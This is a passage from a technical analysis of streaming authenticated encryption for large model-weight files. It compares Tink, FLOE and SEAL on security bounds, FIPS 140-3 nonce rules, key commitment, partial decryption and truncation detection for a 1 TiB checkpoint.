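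Google's *Streaming Authenticated Encryption with Associated Data (Streaming AEAD)* is less reliable on this point, giving the maximum file size with 1 MB segments as 2⁶⁴ bytes in one place and 2⁵¹ bytes in others. Its calculation for the second figure, 2³² × (2²⁰ − 16), actually comes to just under 2⁵² bytes, or 4 PiB. The 2⁶⁴ figure can't be right for any segment size, because even the largest segments would give a limit of about 2⁶³ bytes.

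According to the same page, one main key can encrypt at least 2⁶⁴ files. This figure is cautious because a harmful repeat requires both the salt and the prefix to match, and together they have at least 184 random bits. The chance of such a repeat is about 2⁻⁵⁷ after 2⁶⁴ files and would reach 2⁻³² after roughly 2⁷⁶ files.

### The version with AES-CTR and HMAC

Tink offers a second format that doesn't use GCM. It encrypts with AES in plain counter mode and computes each tag with HMAC. Google's *AES-CTR HMAC Streaming AEAD* describes the same header and the same way of splitting the file, with these differences:

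- HKDF produces 32 extra bytes. The first part of its output is the AES key, and the last 32 bytes are the HMAC key.
- The starting block for AES is 16 bytes long. It contains the 7-byte prefix, the 4-byte segment number, the flag byte and 4 zero bytes, which serve as the block counter.
- The tag is the HMAC of this starting block and the segment's ciphertext. Putting the block into the hash is what ties the segment to its position.

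The tag can be as short as 10 bytes, which probably explains why Google promises only 80 bits of authentication strength for segmented encryption in general. All the predefined types use 32-byte tags, which would add about 32 MiB to the checkpoint if the segments were 1 MiB each.

Google calls this version the more conservative choice and AES-GCM-HKDF the faster one. It doesn't explain why, but one clear advantage of the design is that HMAC has no equivalent of H, the value an attacker can recover when a GCM nonce repeats. If two files with the same associated data had the same salt and prefix, an attacker would still learn the XOR of their plaintexts and could swap segments at the same position between them, but couldn't forge segments with new content.

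### How secure Tink's design is

The original proof for STREAM assumes one key and a unique N for each file, so it doesn't cover Tink's derived keys. Hoang and Shen supplied a proof in 2020. They call Tink's design SE1 and treat the salt, the associated data and the prefix together as one long nonce. Their main result is

advantage against SE1 ≤ advantage against AES-GCM + advantage against the key derivation function

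The proof first replaces the derived keys with truly random ones, a change an attacker could detect only by breaking the key derivation function. Each file then has an independent key, so the rest follows the proof for STREAM with many keys.

To put numbers on the AES-GCM part, Hoang and Shen use an earlier analysis of GCM with many keys. Leaving out constant factors, the bound is

((d + 128)(p + q) + 128σ) / 2ᵏ + σcℓ / 2¹²⁸

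The symbols mean the following:

- k is the length of the derived keys in bits.
- p is the number of AES operations the attacker can afford.
- q is the number of segments that users encrypt or the attacker tries to forge.
- σ is the total length of all the files in blocks, and ℓ is the length of the longest file.
- c is the largest number of files that have the same salt.
- d is the largest number of derived keys that have the same nonce prefix.

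The last term is the familiar risk from the total amount of data, but it now depends mainly on the size of one file. For 4,096 checkpoints of 1 TiB, each with a different salt, the term is about 2⁻⁴⁴. Hoang and Shen show that with random 16-byte salts, c will almost certainly be 5 or less for up to 2⁹⁵ files, so an occasional repeat would do little harm.

The first term covers an attacker who searches for any one of many keys by testing each guess against all the files with the same nonce. The random prefix limits this attack because only a few files share the same prefix. Hoang and Shen show that d almost certainly stays below 224 unless there are more than about 2⁶¹ files.

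The table gives the first term for 128-bit derived keys and an attacker who can afford 2⁸⁰ AES operations.

| Files | Random prefixes | Same prefix for every file |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4,096 | 2⁻³⁹·⁵ | 2⁻³⁶ |
| 2³² | 2⁻³⁹·⁵ | 2⁻¹⁶ |

For a few thousand checkpoints, the prefix hardly matters. It matters a great deal for a service that encrypts billions of files.

### If the random numbers are faulty

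SE1 depends on good random numbers more than it needs to. Hoang and Shen give the example of a system that uses a random salt but always the same prefix, as in the right-hand column of the table. The fixed prefix weakens the protection against key guessing but doesn't break the encryption.

If the salt never changes, all files with the same associated data share one derived key, and only the 7-byte prefix makes their nonces differ. This brings back the limit of 5,793 files. If the salt and the prefix both repeat, as they might when someone restores a virtual machine from a saved state, two files share every nonce.

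Different associated data would prevent the last two failures, because it produces different derived keys even when the salt is the same. Hoang and Shen doubt that this gives much protection in general. It could help a lot for model weights if the associated data names the shard and version, and nobody encrypts two different files under the same label. Also including the training run and the encryption attempt in the label would be safer still.

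Hoang and Shen propose two replacements, SE2 and SE3, that are as secure as SE1 with random nonces but only require nonces to be unique, so a counter is enough.

| | Input to key derivation | Output of key derivation | 7-byte prefix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SE1 (Tink) | Salt and associated data | Derived key | Random, stored in the header |
| SE2 | The whole file nonce | Derived key and prefix | Taken from the output |
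| SE3 | First part of the file nonce | Derived key and secret mask | Second part of the file nonce, XORed with the mask |

In both designs, the key derivation function produces part or all of the prefix that goes into AES-GCM, so the prefix looks random to an attacker. A constant or predictable input therefore can't produce the same prefix for every file.

Hoang and Shen wanted to derive keys with AES instead of HMAC-SHA256 because it would be faster and need less code. But their AES method accepts only 15 bytes of input, which would limit SE2 to 15-byte file nonces. They therefore designed SE3, which puts 15 bytes of the nonce through the derivation and adds the other 7 through the mask, for a total of 22. In both schemes, the AES derivation takes four or six AES operations.

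The speedup helps with small files but is irrelevant for weights, because Tink derives a key only once per file, while encrypting the 1 TiB checkpoint takes about 2³⁶ AES operations.

### What Tink has adopted

Hoang and Shen recommended that Tink's developers switch to SE3, treat the header information as ordinary associated data for AES-GCM, and use 256-bit main keys.

Tink has not adopted the first two. Google's current specification cites Hoang and Shen for a security analysis but still describes SE1, with a random prefix stored unencrypted in the header and the associated data fed into HKDF. An older description, Google's *WIRE FORMAT*, shows the same header and key derivation. Google doesn't give a reason. Changing the format would require a new key type to keep existing files readable.

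For weight files, it may be better to keep the associated data in the key derivation, as Tink does. A wrong label then gives a wrong key, and every segment fails to decrypt. If a program instead attached a label such as "version 12" only to the first segment, a reader who opened segment 500 alone would never check it. Hoang and Shen prefer to process associated data with AES-GCM because it is faster for this than HMAC-SHA256.

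Tink partly supports the third recommendation. It requires the main key to be at least as long as the derived key, so users can choose a 256-bit main key with either length of derived key. But the predefined AES-128 types in Google's 2019 list have 128-bit main keys. Hoang and Shen are concerned that an attacker could test guesses against many main keys at once, although they suspect that this is a limitation of the proof and not a practical attack. The risk is small for a company with only a few main keys.

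The predefined type AES256_GCM_HKDF_1MB has 256-bit main and derived keys. It follows the third recommendation and removes the key-guessing risk that made the random prefix important. It is therefore a better choice for valuable weights than the AES-128 type Google recommends for general use.

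## Changing keys within a file: the FLOE scheme

Tink derives one encryption key for each file. FLOE, short for Fast Lightweight Online Encryption, derives a new key every 2²⁰ segments, so a long file may use many keys. Snowflake, a cloud data company, developed FLOE with Fábrega and colleagues.

Snowflake looked for an existing scheme first. It wanted authenticated encryption that needs only a fixed amount of memory and can run on modules validated under FIPS 140-3, the current version of the US standard for cryptographic modules. Snowflake's *Fast Lightweight Online Encryption (FLOE)* reports that nothing met all three requirements. Fábrega and colleagues give four reasons for rejecting STREAM and Tink:

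- Their nonces don't follow the FIPS 140-3 rules.
- Many validated modules don't let the caller choose a nonce at all.
- With AES-GCM, neither scheme provides commitment.
- Their keys wear out too soon.

### Nonce rules in FIPS 140-3

Section C.H of the FIPS 140-3 implementation guidance lists the permitted ways to choose an AES-GCM nonce as numbered scenarios. *package gcm*, the documentation for part of Go's FIPS module, matches each of the module's nonce layouts to one of these scenarios. The table compares the module's layouts with the usual layout for STREAM and Tink, which has a 7-byte prefix, a 4-byte segment number and a 1-byte final flag.

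| Scenario | Permitted nonce | Do STREAM and Tink fit? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The nonce of a listed protocol, such as TLS or SSH | No, neither is a listed protocol |
| 2 | 96 random bits | No, at most 56 bits are random |
| 3 | 32 bits that encode the module's name, then a 64-bit counter | No, the first 32 bits belong to the file's prefix |
| 5 | The nonce of another well-known standard, such as QUIC | Probably not, as neither has that status |

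Fábrega and colleagues therefore seem to be right that STREAM and Tink don't comply as published. But a compliant scheme doesn't need random nonces, because Scenario 3 permits counters, and they also mention deterministic nonces as an option. A format could derive a key for each file, put the segment number in the 64-bit counter and move the final flag to the associated data.

It is harder to find a module that offers this. Geomys, the company preparing Go's module for validation, wrote in its *Go and FIPS 140 December update* (2025) that the module supported Scenario 3 but didn't yet let other programs use it. Random nonces were available. Go's counter code also requires the counter to keep increasing and isn't safe for concurrent use, so several workers couldn't use it to encrypt different parts of a checkpoint under one key.

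Hardware security modules (HSMs), which hold keys and encrypt data internally, can be stricter. According to Thales' *CKM_AES_GCM*, a Luna HSM in FIPS mode generates the nonce itself and returns it to the caller, which rules out STREAM. It would also rule out producing FLOE segments on the device, because the HSM's nonces are 16 bytes and FLOE's are 12. Another Thales document, *CKM AES GCM*, describes similar behaviour and limits each operation to 64 KB. For model weights, it makes more sense to keep the main key in an HSM and encrypt the segments elsewhere.

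FIPS 140-3 also restricts key derivation. Fábrega and colleagues chose HMAC, which NIST approves for this purpose. They say the rules exclude the method used in DNDK-GCM.

The rules on nonces change fairly often. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements* records several revisions of C.H, including one in September 2025 that added TLS 1.3 to Scenario 1. Anyone who needs a validated product should check the current edition before choosing a format.

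### Key wear in STREAM and Tink

STREAM uses its main key for every segment of every file. If it used random nonces to satisfy Scenario 2, NIST's cap of 2³² encryptions would apply to all the files under that key combined, whereas in Tink it would apply to each file separately.

This objection to Tink is weak for model weights, because 2³² segments of 1 MiB could hold thousands of the example checkpoints. It is stronger for a company that wants small segments in very large files.

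### How FLOE encrypts a file

FLOE takes a main key K and associated data G for the whole file, such as "model X, version 12, shard 3". It generates a random 32-byte file nonce N. The function F below is HMAC-SHA-384 applied to its inputs joined end to end. "Params" is a short code for the cipher, the key derivation function and the segment length.

```
start(K, G):
    N  = 32 random bytes
    T  = F(K, params, N, "HEADER_TAG:", G), cut to 32 bytes
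    Km = F(K, params, N, "MESSAGE_KEY:", G), 48 bytes
    write params, N, T

encrypt_segment(i, flag, M):
    e  = i with its lowest 20 bits set to 0
    Ke = F(Km, params, N, "DEK:", e, G), cut to 32 bytes
    A  = i in 8 bytes, flag in 1 byte
    R  = 12 random bytes
    C  = AES-GCM(key Ke, nonce R, associated data A, plaintext M)
    h  = FF FF FF FF if flag = 0, otherwise the segment's total length
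    write h, R, C and its tag
```

The header tag T lets the reader check the key, file nonce, associated data and parameters before decrypting any weights. If the version label is wrong, decryption therefore stops at the header.

Each file has its own message key Km. If it leaks, an attacker can read that file but learns nothing about K or other files. A company can therefore keep K in a separate, better protected program that only starts each file's encryption or decryption and sends the message key to the machines that process the segments.

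FLOE encrypts each segment with the epoch key Ke. Clearing the lowest 20 bits of the segment number gives the same value for 2²⁰ segments in a row, so segments 0 to 1,048,575 share a key and segment 1,048,576 starts the next epoch. A program can derive the key once and keep it until the epoch ends. It can also jump to any segment and derive its key without processing the earlier segments.

The fixed labels separate the three uses of F, so publishing T reveals nothing useful about Km. Everything before G is encoded unambiguously, with segment numbers always written in 8 bytes. This avoids the ambiguity that undermined Nextcloud's format.

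FLOE's random nonces don't carry the segment number or final flag, so both go in the associated data for AES-GCM. If an attacker moves a segment within its epoch, the reader uses the same key and nonce but different associated data. GHASH then changes by the difference between the two associated-data blocks multiplied by a power of H. That product is zero only if H is zero, so the tag check fails in every other case. A segment from another epoch, file or version was encrypted under a different key, so its tag check also fails, except with negligible probability.

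The 4 bytes at the start of each segment show whether it is the last one, and they have no tag of their own. If an attacker cuts a file after segment 9 and edits those bytes to make segment 9 look final, the reader puts a flag of 1 in the associated data. The owner encrypted the segment with a flag of 0, so the tag check fails.

Many encryption schemes return the same error for every failure because detailed errors can help an attacker. Fábrega and colleagues extend their security definitions to cover a version of FLOE that returns separate errors, and argue that this version remains secure. An operator can then distinguish a wrong key or label, which causes a failure at the header, from a damaged segment.

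A repeated file nonce also does less damage in FLOE than in STREAM. If two files with the same label had the same N, they would share epoch keys, but each segment would still have its own random GCM nonce. An attacker could swap segments at the same position between the files but wouldn't get a repeated keystream. This protection is lost if the random number generator repeats all of its output.

Updating one segment in place is still unsafe. The security proof assumes that a program encrypts each position only once. If a company replaced segment 500 with new weights under the same file nonce, an attacker could put the old segment 500 back and its tag would still be valid. The Internet-Draft *Random-Access Authenticated Encryption* (Sullivan, 2026) specifies a related scheme, SEAL, with a separate profile for files that change.

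### Commitment

A ciphertext normally passes authentication under only one key, but someone who knows two AES-GCM keys can construct a ciphertext that passes under both and decrypts to different data with each.

Suppose a dishonest supplier sends the same encrypted file to an auditor and a customer but gives them different keys. The auditor and customer compare hashes of the encrypted file and conclude that they have the same model. However, the two keys could decrypt the file to different models, with only the auditor receiving the version that passed the audit.

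Preparing such a file takes some work because the supplier can freely choose each byte of plaintext for only one of the two keys. The other key decrypts that byte to noise, so the file format must let each reader skip the parts meant for the other reader. A company that encrypts its own weights and trusts everyone who holds the keys has little reason to worry about this attack.

Fábrega and colleagues proved that STREAM commits to its key, nonce and associated data if the cipher inside it does, and they say the same argument applies to Tink. Tink's AES-GCM version doesn't commit to them because AES-GCM doesn't, but its version with AES-CTR and HMAC does, because it derives both keys together instead of choosing them independently.

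FLOE gets commitment from its header, whatever cipher it uses for the segments. The auditor and the customer would both have to accept the same 32-byte tag T, so the supplier would need two different combinations of key, nonce and label that produce the same tag. Finding such a collision should take about 2¹²⁸ HMAC computations.

The header doesn't commit to each segment's position, because T is the same for the whole file. The position appears only in the associated data, and AES-GCM doesn't commit to that data. Someone who knows the key could therefore construct one segment that is valid at two positions.

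With FLOE's AES-GCM version, this should be possible only if the positions are in different epochs. Within an epoch, the GHASH argument above shows that even someone who knows the key can't make one segment whose tag is valid for two different position numbers. Someone without the key can't exploit the gap in either case.

Fábrega and colleagues suggest closing this gap by storing the segment number and final flag in each segment, which would add 9 bytes per segment, or about 9 MB for a million segments. They treat this kind of commitment as necessary only for some applications. A weight loader normally tracks which position it is reading, so an attacker cannot choose the position.

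### The security bound

The proof is much like the one for Tink. It first treats the header tags and message keys as random values, then does the same for the epoch keys. This leaves AES-GCM under many independent random keys, each used for one epoch.

Suppose users fill E epochs, each with m segments of L blocks. The two main terms in the bound on an attacker's advantage are

E·(m(L + 1) + 1)² / 2¹²⁹ + E·m(m − 1) / 2⁹⁷

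These are the two formulas for a single AES-GCM key, multiplied by the number of epochs. The first term covers the amount of data under each key, and the second covers the chance of a repeated nonce. Because m is fixed, the risk grows only in proportion to the amount of data.

The full bound has four smaller terms:

| Risk | Term | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Telling HMAC-SHA-384 apart from a random function | Twice the attacker's advantage | No figure, but no practical attack is known |
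| Guessing an AES key | q(p + q) / 2²⁵⁵ | 2⁻¹³¹ for 2⁴⁴ segments and 2⁸⁰ guesses |
| Forging a segment | v(L + 10) / 2¹²⁷ | 2⁻¹¹¹ for one attempt on a 1 MiB segment |
| Forging a header tag | w / 2²⁵⁶ | 2⁻²⁵⁶ for one attempt |

Here q is the number of encrypted segments, p is the number of AES operations the attacker can perform, and v and w are the numbers of forgery attempts. The term for forged segments assumes that blocks and attempts total at most 2⁶⁴ in the most heavily used part of the workload.

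For 1 MB segments and 2²⁰ segments per epoch, Fábrega and colleagues simplify the two main terms to 33Q / 2¹⁰², where Q is the total number of bytes encrypted. This expression reaches 2⁻³² when Q is 2⁷⁰ / 33, or about 2⁶⁵ bytes. They give this amount as 32 exabytes and as 32,786 petabytes, both in binary units, but the second figure should be 32,768. Snowflake repeats the 2⁶⁵ figure in its description of FLOE.

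The result appears to be about twice as high as the formula allows. The paper's formula measures the segment length in bits, to match AES's 128-bit blocks, but the example enters 2²⁰, which is the length in bytes. This makes the term for the amount of data 64 times too small. In consistent units:

1. One epoch holds 2²⁰ segments of 2¹⁶ blocks, or 1 TiB.
2. The data term for one epoch is (2³⁶)² / 2¹²⁹ = 2⁻⁵⁷.
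3. The nonce term is 2⁴⁰ / 2⁹⁷ = 2⁻⁵⁷.
4. Together they make 2⁻⁵⁶, so the total reaches 2⁻³² after 2²⁴ epochs, or 2⁶⁴ bytes.

That still covers almost 17 million of the example checkpoints, so the correction has no practical effect on the choice of scheme, but it does affect the advice about segment size. With consistent units, larger segments improve security only up to about 1 MiB if several segments share a key, the same crossover point as for a single key. Fábrega and colleagues conclude that larger segments always improve security in this case.

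Shorter epochs would lower both terms but require more key derivations. If every segment had its own key, the nonce term would disappear, but a 1 TiB file in 4 KiB segments would need 268 million epoch keys instead of 256.

### FLOE on the 1 TiB checkpoint

The table gives the two main terms for segments that hold exactly 1 MiB or 4 KiB of weights.

| | One file, 1 MiB segments | One file, 4 KiB segments | 16 shards, 1 MiB segments |
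| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Segments in each file | 2²⁰ | 2²⁸ | 2¹⁶ |
| Epochs in total | 1 | 256 | 16 |
| Nonce term | 2⁻⁵⁷ | 2⁻⁴⁹ | 2⁻⁶¹ |
| Data term | 2⁻⁵⁷ | 2⁻⁶⁵ | 2⁻⁶¹ |

With 1 MiB segments, the whole file fits in one epoch, so changing keys within the file makes no difference. The benefit comes from giving each file its own message key. After 4,096 such checkpoints, the two terms add up to about 2⁻⁴⁴, compared with 2⁻³² if one AES-GCM key with random nonces encrypted them all.

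With 4 KiB segments, using a single key for the whole file would give a 2⁻⁴¹ chance of a repeated nonce. Splitting the file into 256 epochs makes a repeat 256 times less likely.

Sixteen separate shards each have their own file nonce and message key. At 1 MiB per segment, each shard uses only a sixteenth of an epoch, so both risks are lower than for the single file.

The figures change slightly in real software because the segment length includes 32 bytes of overhead: 4 for the segment header, 12 for the nonce and 16 for the tag. In *fast-floe*, a Rust library, a 1 MiB segment has room for 1,048,544 bytes of weights.

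| Encrypted segment length | 1 MiB | 4 KiB |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Segments in the checkpoint | 1,048,609 | 270,549,122 |
| Epochs | 2 | 259 |
| Extra storage, not counting the file header | 33.6 MB | 8.66 GB |

The second epoch in the 1 MiB column contains only 33 segments, which makes it a useful test case. If a program fails to change keys, a correct reader will reject its file near the end. FLOE needs about twice as much extra storage as Tink, mainly because it stores a nonce with every segment.

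FLOE's AES-GCM version allows 2⁴⁰ segments per file, a limit defined as a constant in *floe-rs*, another Rust implementation (Jelić, 2026). With 1 MiB segments, a file can be up to 1 EiB, about a million times the size of the example checkpoint. With 4 KiB segments, the maximum is 4 PiB, 256 times Tink's maximum for the same segment size.

### Specification, software and deployment

Snowflake publishes the specification with test data and reference code in C++, Go, Java and Rust. It describes this code as teaching code and does not promise that it is fit for production. Snowflake also says that FLOE needs only SHA-256 and AES-GCM, but the AES-GCM version uses SHA-384, so a developer should follow the specification on this point.

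Snowflake keeps another copy of the specification with the Community Cryptography Specification Project (C2SP). *The Community Cryptography Specification Project* explains that each document's maintainers decide its contents without seeking consensus, and that the results are specifications rather than standards. FLOE therefore doesn't have the formal status of AES-GCM, although it can be built from NIST-approved parts.

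Snowflake seems to have started using FLOE. In December 2025, Fábrega and colleagues wrote that the company would soon use it in production, and the abstract for their talk at Real World Crypto 2026 still described deployment as planned. Snowflake now says its client-side code uses a Java FLOE library. The company reports no known security issues in the design, but the outside experts it names are from Cornell and UNC, the universities of the paper's other authors. FLOE has had much less time to attract independent scrutiny than STREAM, which dates from 2015.

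Frank Denis maintains a version in the Zig programming language. *fast-floe* works with four cryptography libraries and produces the same file format with each. Jelić's *floe-rs* is at an earlier stage, and its introduction, *FLOE*, warns that it is not ready for production.

Using FLOE doesn't by itself make a product FIPS-compliant, because the cryptography has to run in a validated module. Jelić draws each GCM nonce from a random number generator supplied by the calling program and passes the nonce to AES-GCM. A developer using a module that generates its own nonces would have to replace that step.

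*fast-floe* also leaves some of the work to the calling program. A program that writes an encrypted file must call a function to finish it, or the file will have no final segment. A program that reads the file as a stream must make a similar call to confirm that the final segment is there and nothing follows it. A loader that stops once it has enough bytes for its tensors would skip this check.

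## Decrypting one part of a large weight file

A program that needs only some of a checkpoint's tensors can fetch and check just the segments that contain them. But if it stops before reaching the final flag, it can't verify that the rest of the file exists.

### Reading one matrix from the 1 TiB file

Suppose a program needs one matrix from the 1 TiB checkpoint, which is stored as a single file in Tink's format with 1 MiB segments and a 32-byte salt. The matrix has 8,192 × 8,192 weights in BF16, so it takes up 128 MiB (134,217,728 bytes).

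1. Fetch the first 1 MiB of the file, which contains Tink's 40-byte header and segment 0. Derive the key from the salt and the file's label, decrypt segment 0 and check its tag.
2. Read the safetensors header from the plaintext. In this example it is 99,992 bytes long and gives the matrix the offsets 600,000,000,000 and 600,134,217,728. Adding the header and the 8 bytes before it puts the matrix at bytes 600,000,100,000 to 600,134,317,727 of the unencrypted file.
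3. Find the segments. Each one holds 1,048,560 bytes of plaintext, except that segment 0 holds 40 fewer. Byte x is therefore in segment ⌊(x + 40) / 1,048,560⌋, and from segment 1 onwards the remainder is its position within the segment. The matrix starts in segment 572,213 at position 436,760 and ends in segment 572,341 at position 438,807.
4. Fetch the ciphertext. Segment i starts at byte i × 1,048,576 of the encrypted file, so these 129 segments occupy bytes 600,008,818,688 to 600,144,084,991.
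5. Decrypt each segment using the nonce for its number and a final flag of 0. Check each tag before using the plaintext.
6. Discard the first 436,760 bytes of the first segment, and keep only the first 438,808 bytes of the last one. The remaining 134,217,728 bytes are the matrix.

The program reads 130 MiB to get 128 MiB of weights. Reading small tensors is less efficient because the program has to read at least one full segment to check even a 16 KiB vector of 8,192 weights.

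The offsets need no separate protection because the safetensors header is part of the plaintext. An attacker who changes an offset changes segment 0, so its tag check fails. The program must check that tag before it uses the header length, or an attacker could make it request an enormous header. If the header is too long for segment 0, the program must also check segment 1 before parsing the header.

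The same method works for formats that store their header separately. If the header has H bytes and each segment holds P bytes of plaintext in Z bytes of storage, plaintext byte x is in segment ⌊x / P⌋, which starts at byte H + ⌊x / P⌋ × Z of the encrypted file. For FLOE with 1 MiB segments, P is 1,048,544 and Z is 1,048,576. A FLOE reader must also derive the key for that segment's epoch.

Tags don't detect mistakes in this arithmetic. A program that didn't account for the 16-byte tags and divided by 1,048,576 would start nine segments too early. Every tag would verify, and the program would load genuine weights from the wrong part of the model. Leaving out the 40-byte header would shift the matrix by 20 weights, again without an error.

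Loaders often split a matrix between GPUs, and the direction of the split greatly affects how much each GPU's process must decrypt. Safetensors stores a matrix row by row. If each of eight GPUs needs 1,024 consecutive rows, its share is a contiguous 16 MiB that spans about 17 segments. If each needs 1,024 columns, its share is 2 KiB from every row, spread over all 129 segments. Each GPU's process would then have to decrypt the whole matrix and discard seven-eighths of it. It is more efficient for one process to decrypt the matrix and distribute the pieces.

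### Truncation outside the requested range

These checks confirm that someone with the key encrypted these bytes for this position in this file, and that the file's label matches the one the program supplied. If the storage service replaced the file with another version between steps 1 and 4, the tag checks would fail because the new version has a different salt and therefore a different key.

The program does not verify the segments it skips, so an attacker could have removed everything after segment 800,000 and the matrix would still load correctly.

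Random-access interfaces make it easy to overlook checking the last segment. In the interface Fábrega and colleagues define, the calling program requests a single segment by passing its number and final flag. The library checks that the segment matches these values, but it doesn't require the program to read the last segment. A program that reads the file from start to end does so anyway.

A program can solve this by checking the last segment first. The storage service should report an encrypted length of 1,099,528,405,304 bytes for the example file. Dividing by 1,048,576 and rounding up gives 1,048,593 segments, so the last one is number 1,048,592, counting from 0. The program fetches its 312 bytes and decrypts them with a final flag of 1. If the tag is valid, the owner's file ended there. The program can then calculate the plaintext length, 2⁴⁰ bytes, and compare it with the end of the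 last tensor in the safetensors header.

Requesting the last segment as well reveals a shortened file before the program loads any weights. It doesn't verify the segments in between, but reading a missing or damaged one will fail. If 16 machines load different parts of a model and together check every segment, including the last, they have verified the whole file.

Developers need to know where each format marks the end of the encrypted data. OpenPGP, a standard for encrypted email and files, adds an extra tag over an empty string, while Tink sets the final flag on the last segment of data. Sullivan's Internet-Draft on random-access encryption incorrectly describes Tink as also ending with an extra tag.

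The check is reliable only if only one valid segment has ever existed at each position. Suppose a format lets a company append data to an existing file. The company then has to re-encrypt the segment that used to be last, changing its final flag from 1 to 0. An attacker who kept the old copy of that segment can put it back and delete everything after it.

A crash can cause the same problem. Suppose a job encrypts a file while another program is still writing it, and marks segment 900,000 as the last. The job fails, the file grows, and the job restarts with the same salt. Segment 900,000 now has a flag of 0, so no nonce repeats, but the abandoned copy is still valid as a final segment. *SEAL Cipher Suites and Instantiations* (Sullivan, 2026), a companion to the first draft, therefore requires a new salt whenever a program retries an incomplete write-once file.

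### Encrypting segments out of order

Several machines can encrypt different parts of a STREAM file at once, but whether a security proof covers this depends on the order in which the attacker in the proof can request encryptions.

Hoang and Shen proved STREAM and Tink secure under a definition called nOAE2. In this definition, the attacker can have many files encrypted under many keys and can switch between files at any time. When submitting altered files, the attacker can choose which segments to decrypt and in what order. Hoang and Shen added this freedom to an older definition because users may want to read a small part of a huge file without decrypting it from the beginning. The attacker must still request encryption of each file's segments in order.

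Fábrega and colleagues removed that restriction in a definition called ra-ROR, short for random-access real-or-random. It compares two situations:

- In the real one, the attacker can encrypt and decrypt segments at any position, in any order, across many files and keys.
- In the ideal one, every encryption request returns random bytes and every decryption request returns an error.

A scheme is secure if the attacker can hardly tell which situation they are in. The attacker may not reuse a file nonce under the same key. They also may not submit a segment for decryption at the position where they obtained it, since that would immediately reveal which situation they are in.

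Any scheme that meets ra-ROR also meets nOAE2, but the reverse isn't true. Fábrega and colleagues show this by adding a deliberate flaw to a scheme like STREAM:

1. Every encrypted segment starts with a code that depends on a secret key for the file and on the segment's number. After the code comes a string that is normally random.
2. If the plaintext of segment 7 happens to equal the code for segment 8, the string in segment 7 is all zeros instead.

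This scheme meets nOAE2 but is insecure when segments are encrypted out of order. An attacker who can choose the order encrypts segment 8 first, reads its code and submits it as the plaintext of segment 7. The zeros then show that the ciphertext isn't random. If segments must be encrypted in order, the attacker sees the code for segment 8 too late to use it in segment 7. Starting again doesn't help, because a new file nonce changes all the codes.

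Such a scheme is contrived, but its existence means that a proof under nOAE2 isn't enough for parallel encryption. Fábrega and colleagues therefore proved separately that STREAM meets ra-ROR. Tink runs STREAM under a derived key, so the same argument should apply to Tink.

The proof still assumes that nobody encrypts two different plaintexts for the same position. A job scheduler could violate this assumption by giving a slow worker's segment to a second worker. If training changes the weights in the meantime, the two workers encrypt different data with the same nonce. Repeating the work is harmless only when both encrypt the same bytes, because STREAM then produces the same ciphertext. Workers should therefore encrypt from an immutable copy of the checkpoint.

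### SEAL: replacing segments in an encrypted file

If a company changes one segment of a file, STREAM, Tink and FLOE all require it to encrypt the whole file again. Sullivan's SEAL construction has a mode that avoids this. It uses the random-access interface from Fábrega and colleagues and adds two operations, one that replaces a segment and one that checks all the segments together.

The newest version of the main draft seems to be 03, dated 23 July 2026. Sullivan's previous version, also from July, had one profile for write-once files and one for files that change. Version 03 adds a profile for files that only grow, and moves the file layouts and recommended settings to the companion draft. Both drafts are works in progress, and a full security proof is still in preparation.

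SEAL derives several values, including a key for the segments and a commitment, from a random 32-byte content key and a random 32-byte salt. The commitment also covers the settings and a label for the whole file. The writer stores the commitment in the file, and a reader checks it before decrypting anything, as with FLOE's header tag.

In the write-once profile, SEAL builds each nonce from a secret starting value, the segment number and the final flag, so it works much like STREAM. The rewritable profile needs more protection because an attacker could replace an updated segment with its old version. The same weakness makes in-place updates unsafe in FLOE.

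SEAL detects this with a snapshot, an authenticated value that binds all the current segments and their count. Snapshots are optional for write-once files and required for rewritable ones. The table compares the checks for files without a label.

| Attack | Write-once file, tags only | Rewritable file, tags only | Rewritable file with snapshot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altering a segment | Detected | Detected | Detected |
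| Moving a segment | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Restoring an old segment at the same position | Impossible, as no older one exists | Missed | Detected |
| Cutting off the end | Detected if the reader checks the last segment | Can be missed | Detected |
| Restoring the whole old file | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Sullivan warns that a reader who opens one segment without checking the snapshot gets only the guarantees of that segment's tag. A program that needs fast partial reads from a rewritable file must therefore either check the snapshot each time or accept that some weights may be out of date.

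With AES-GCM, rewritable files need a random nonce for every write, because a nonce built from the segment number would repeat when that segment was rewritten. Sullivan's recommended settings give each group of 65,536 segments its own key. Under NIST's cap of 2³² encryptions per key, a company could write each segment about 65,536 times.

An attacker can also exploit updates to the snapshot. Suppose they restore an old version of segment 500 together with the old snapshot, and a program then changes segment 900 and updates the stored snapshot without checking it. The new snapshot is valid and covers the old segment 500. The program must therefore check the whole snapshot before each update or keep a trusted copy elsewhere. A crash between writing a segment and writing the snapshot also leaves the file inconsistent, so the application needs a way to recover.

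Replacing individual segments is probably not worth these complications for most model weights. Ordinary fine-tuning changes weights throughout the model, so a company would have to rewrite most of the file anyway. A released version should never change in place, because machines might load a mixture of old and new weights during the update. Replacing segments makes more sense for a working copy in which only one or two layers change.

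### Snapshot metadata for 1 TiB

SEAL allows segments of 16 KiB or 64 KiB. At 64 KiB, the 1 TiB checkpoint has 2²⁴ segments, or about 16.8 million. The amount of metadata depends on how SEAL computes the snapshot.

The method for frequent changes, a masked multiset hash, puts each segment's number and tag through a keyed function and XORs the results. To replace a segment, a program XORs out the old result and XORs in the new one, without reading any other segment. But a reader needs every tag in the file to check the snapshot. Duplicates cancel out in an XOR, so the reader must also check that each segment number appears exactly once.

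The method for partial reads is an epoch digest tree:

1. For each segment, store a 32-byte hash of the ciphertext beside the 16-byte tag. These 48 bytes are the segment's leaf.
2. Compute a keyed 32-byte hash, called a head, over the leaves of each epoch of 1,024 segments.
3. Compute the snapshot as a keyed hash over all the heads, together with the number of segments and the commitment.

For the example checkpoint, the leaves take up 48 × 2²⁴ bytes, or 768 MiB. There are 16,384 epochs, so the heads take up 512 KiB. Another 96 bytes hold the salt, commitment and snapshot. The total is 805,830,752 bytes, or about 0.07% of the checkpoint.

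The table compares three of Sullivan's ready-made configurations, using AES-256-GCM and SHA-256.

| | SEAL-simple | SEAL-attachment | SEAL-editable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can segments change? | No | No | Yes |
| Snapshot method | None | Epoch digest tree | Masked multiset hash |
| Metadata per segment | 16 bytes | 48 bytes | 28 bytes |
| Metadata for 1 TiB | 256 MiB | 768.5 MiB | 448 MiB |
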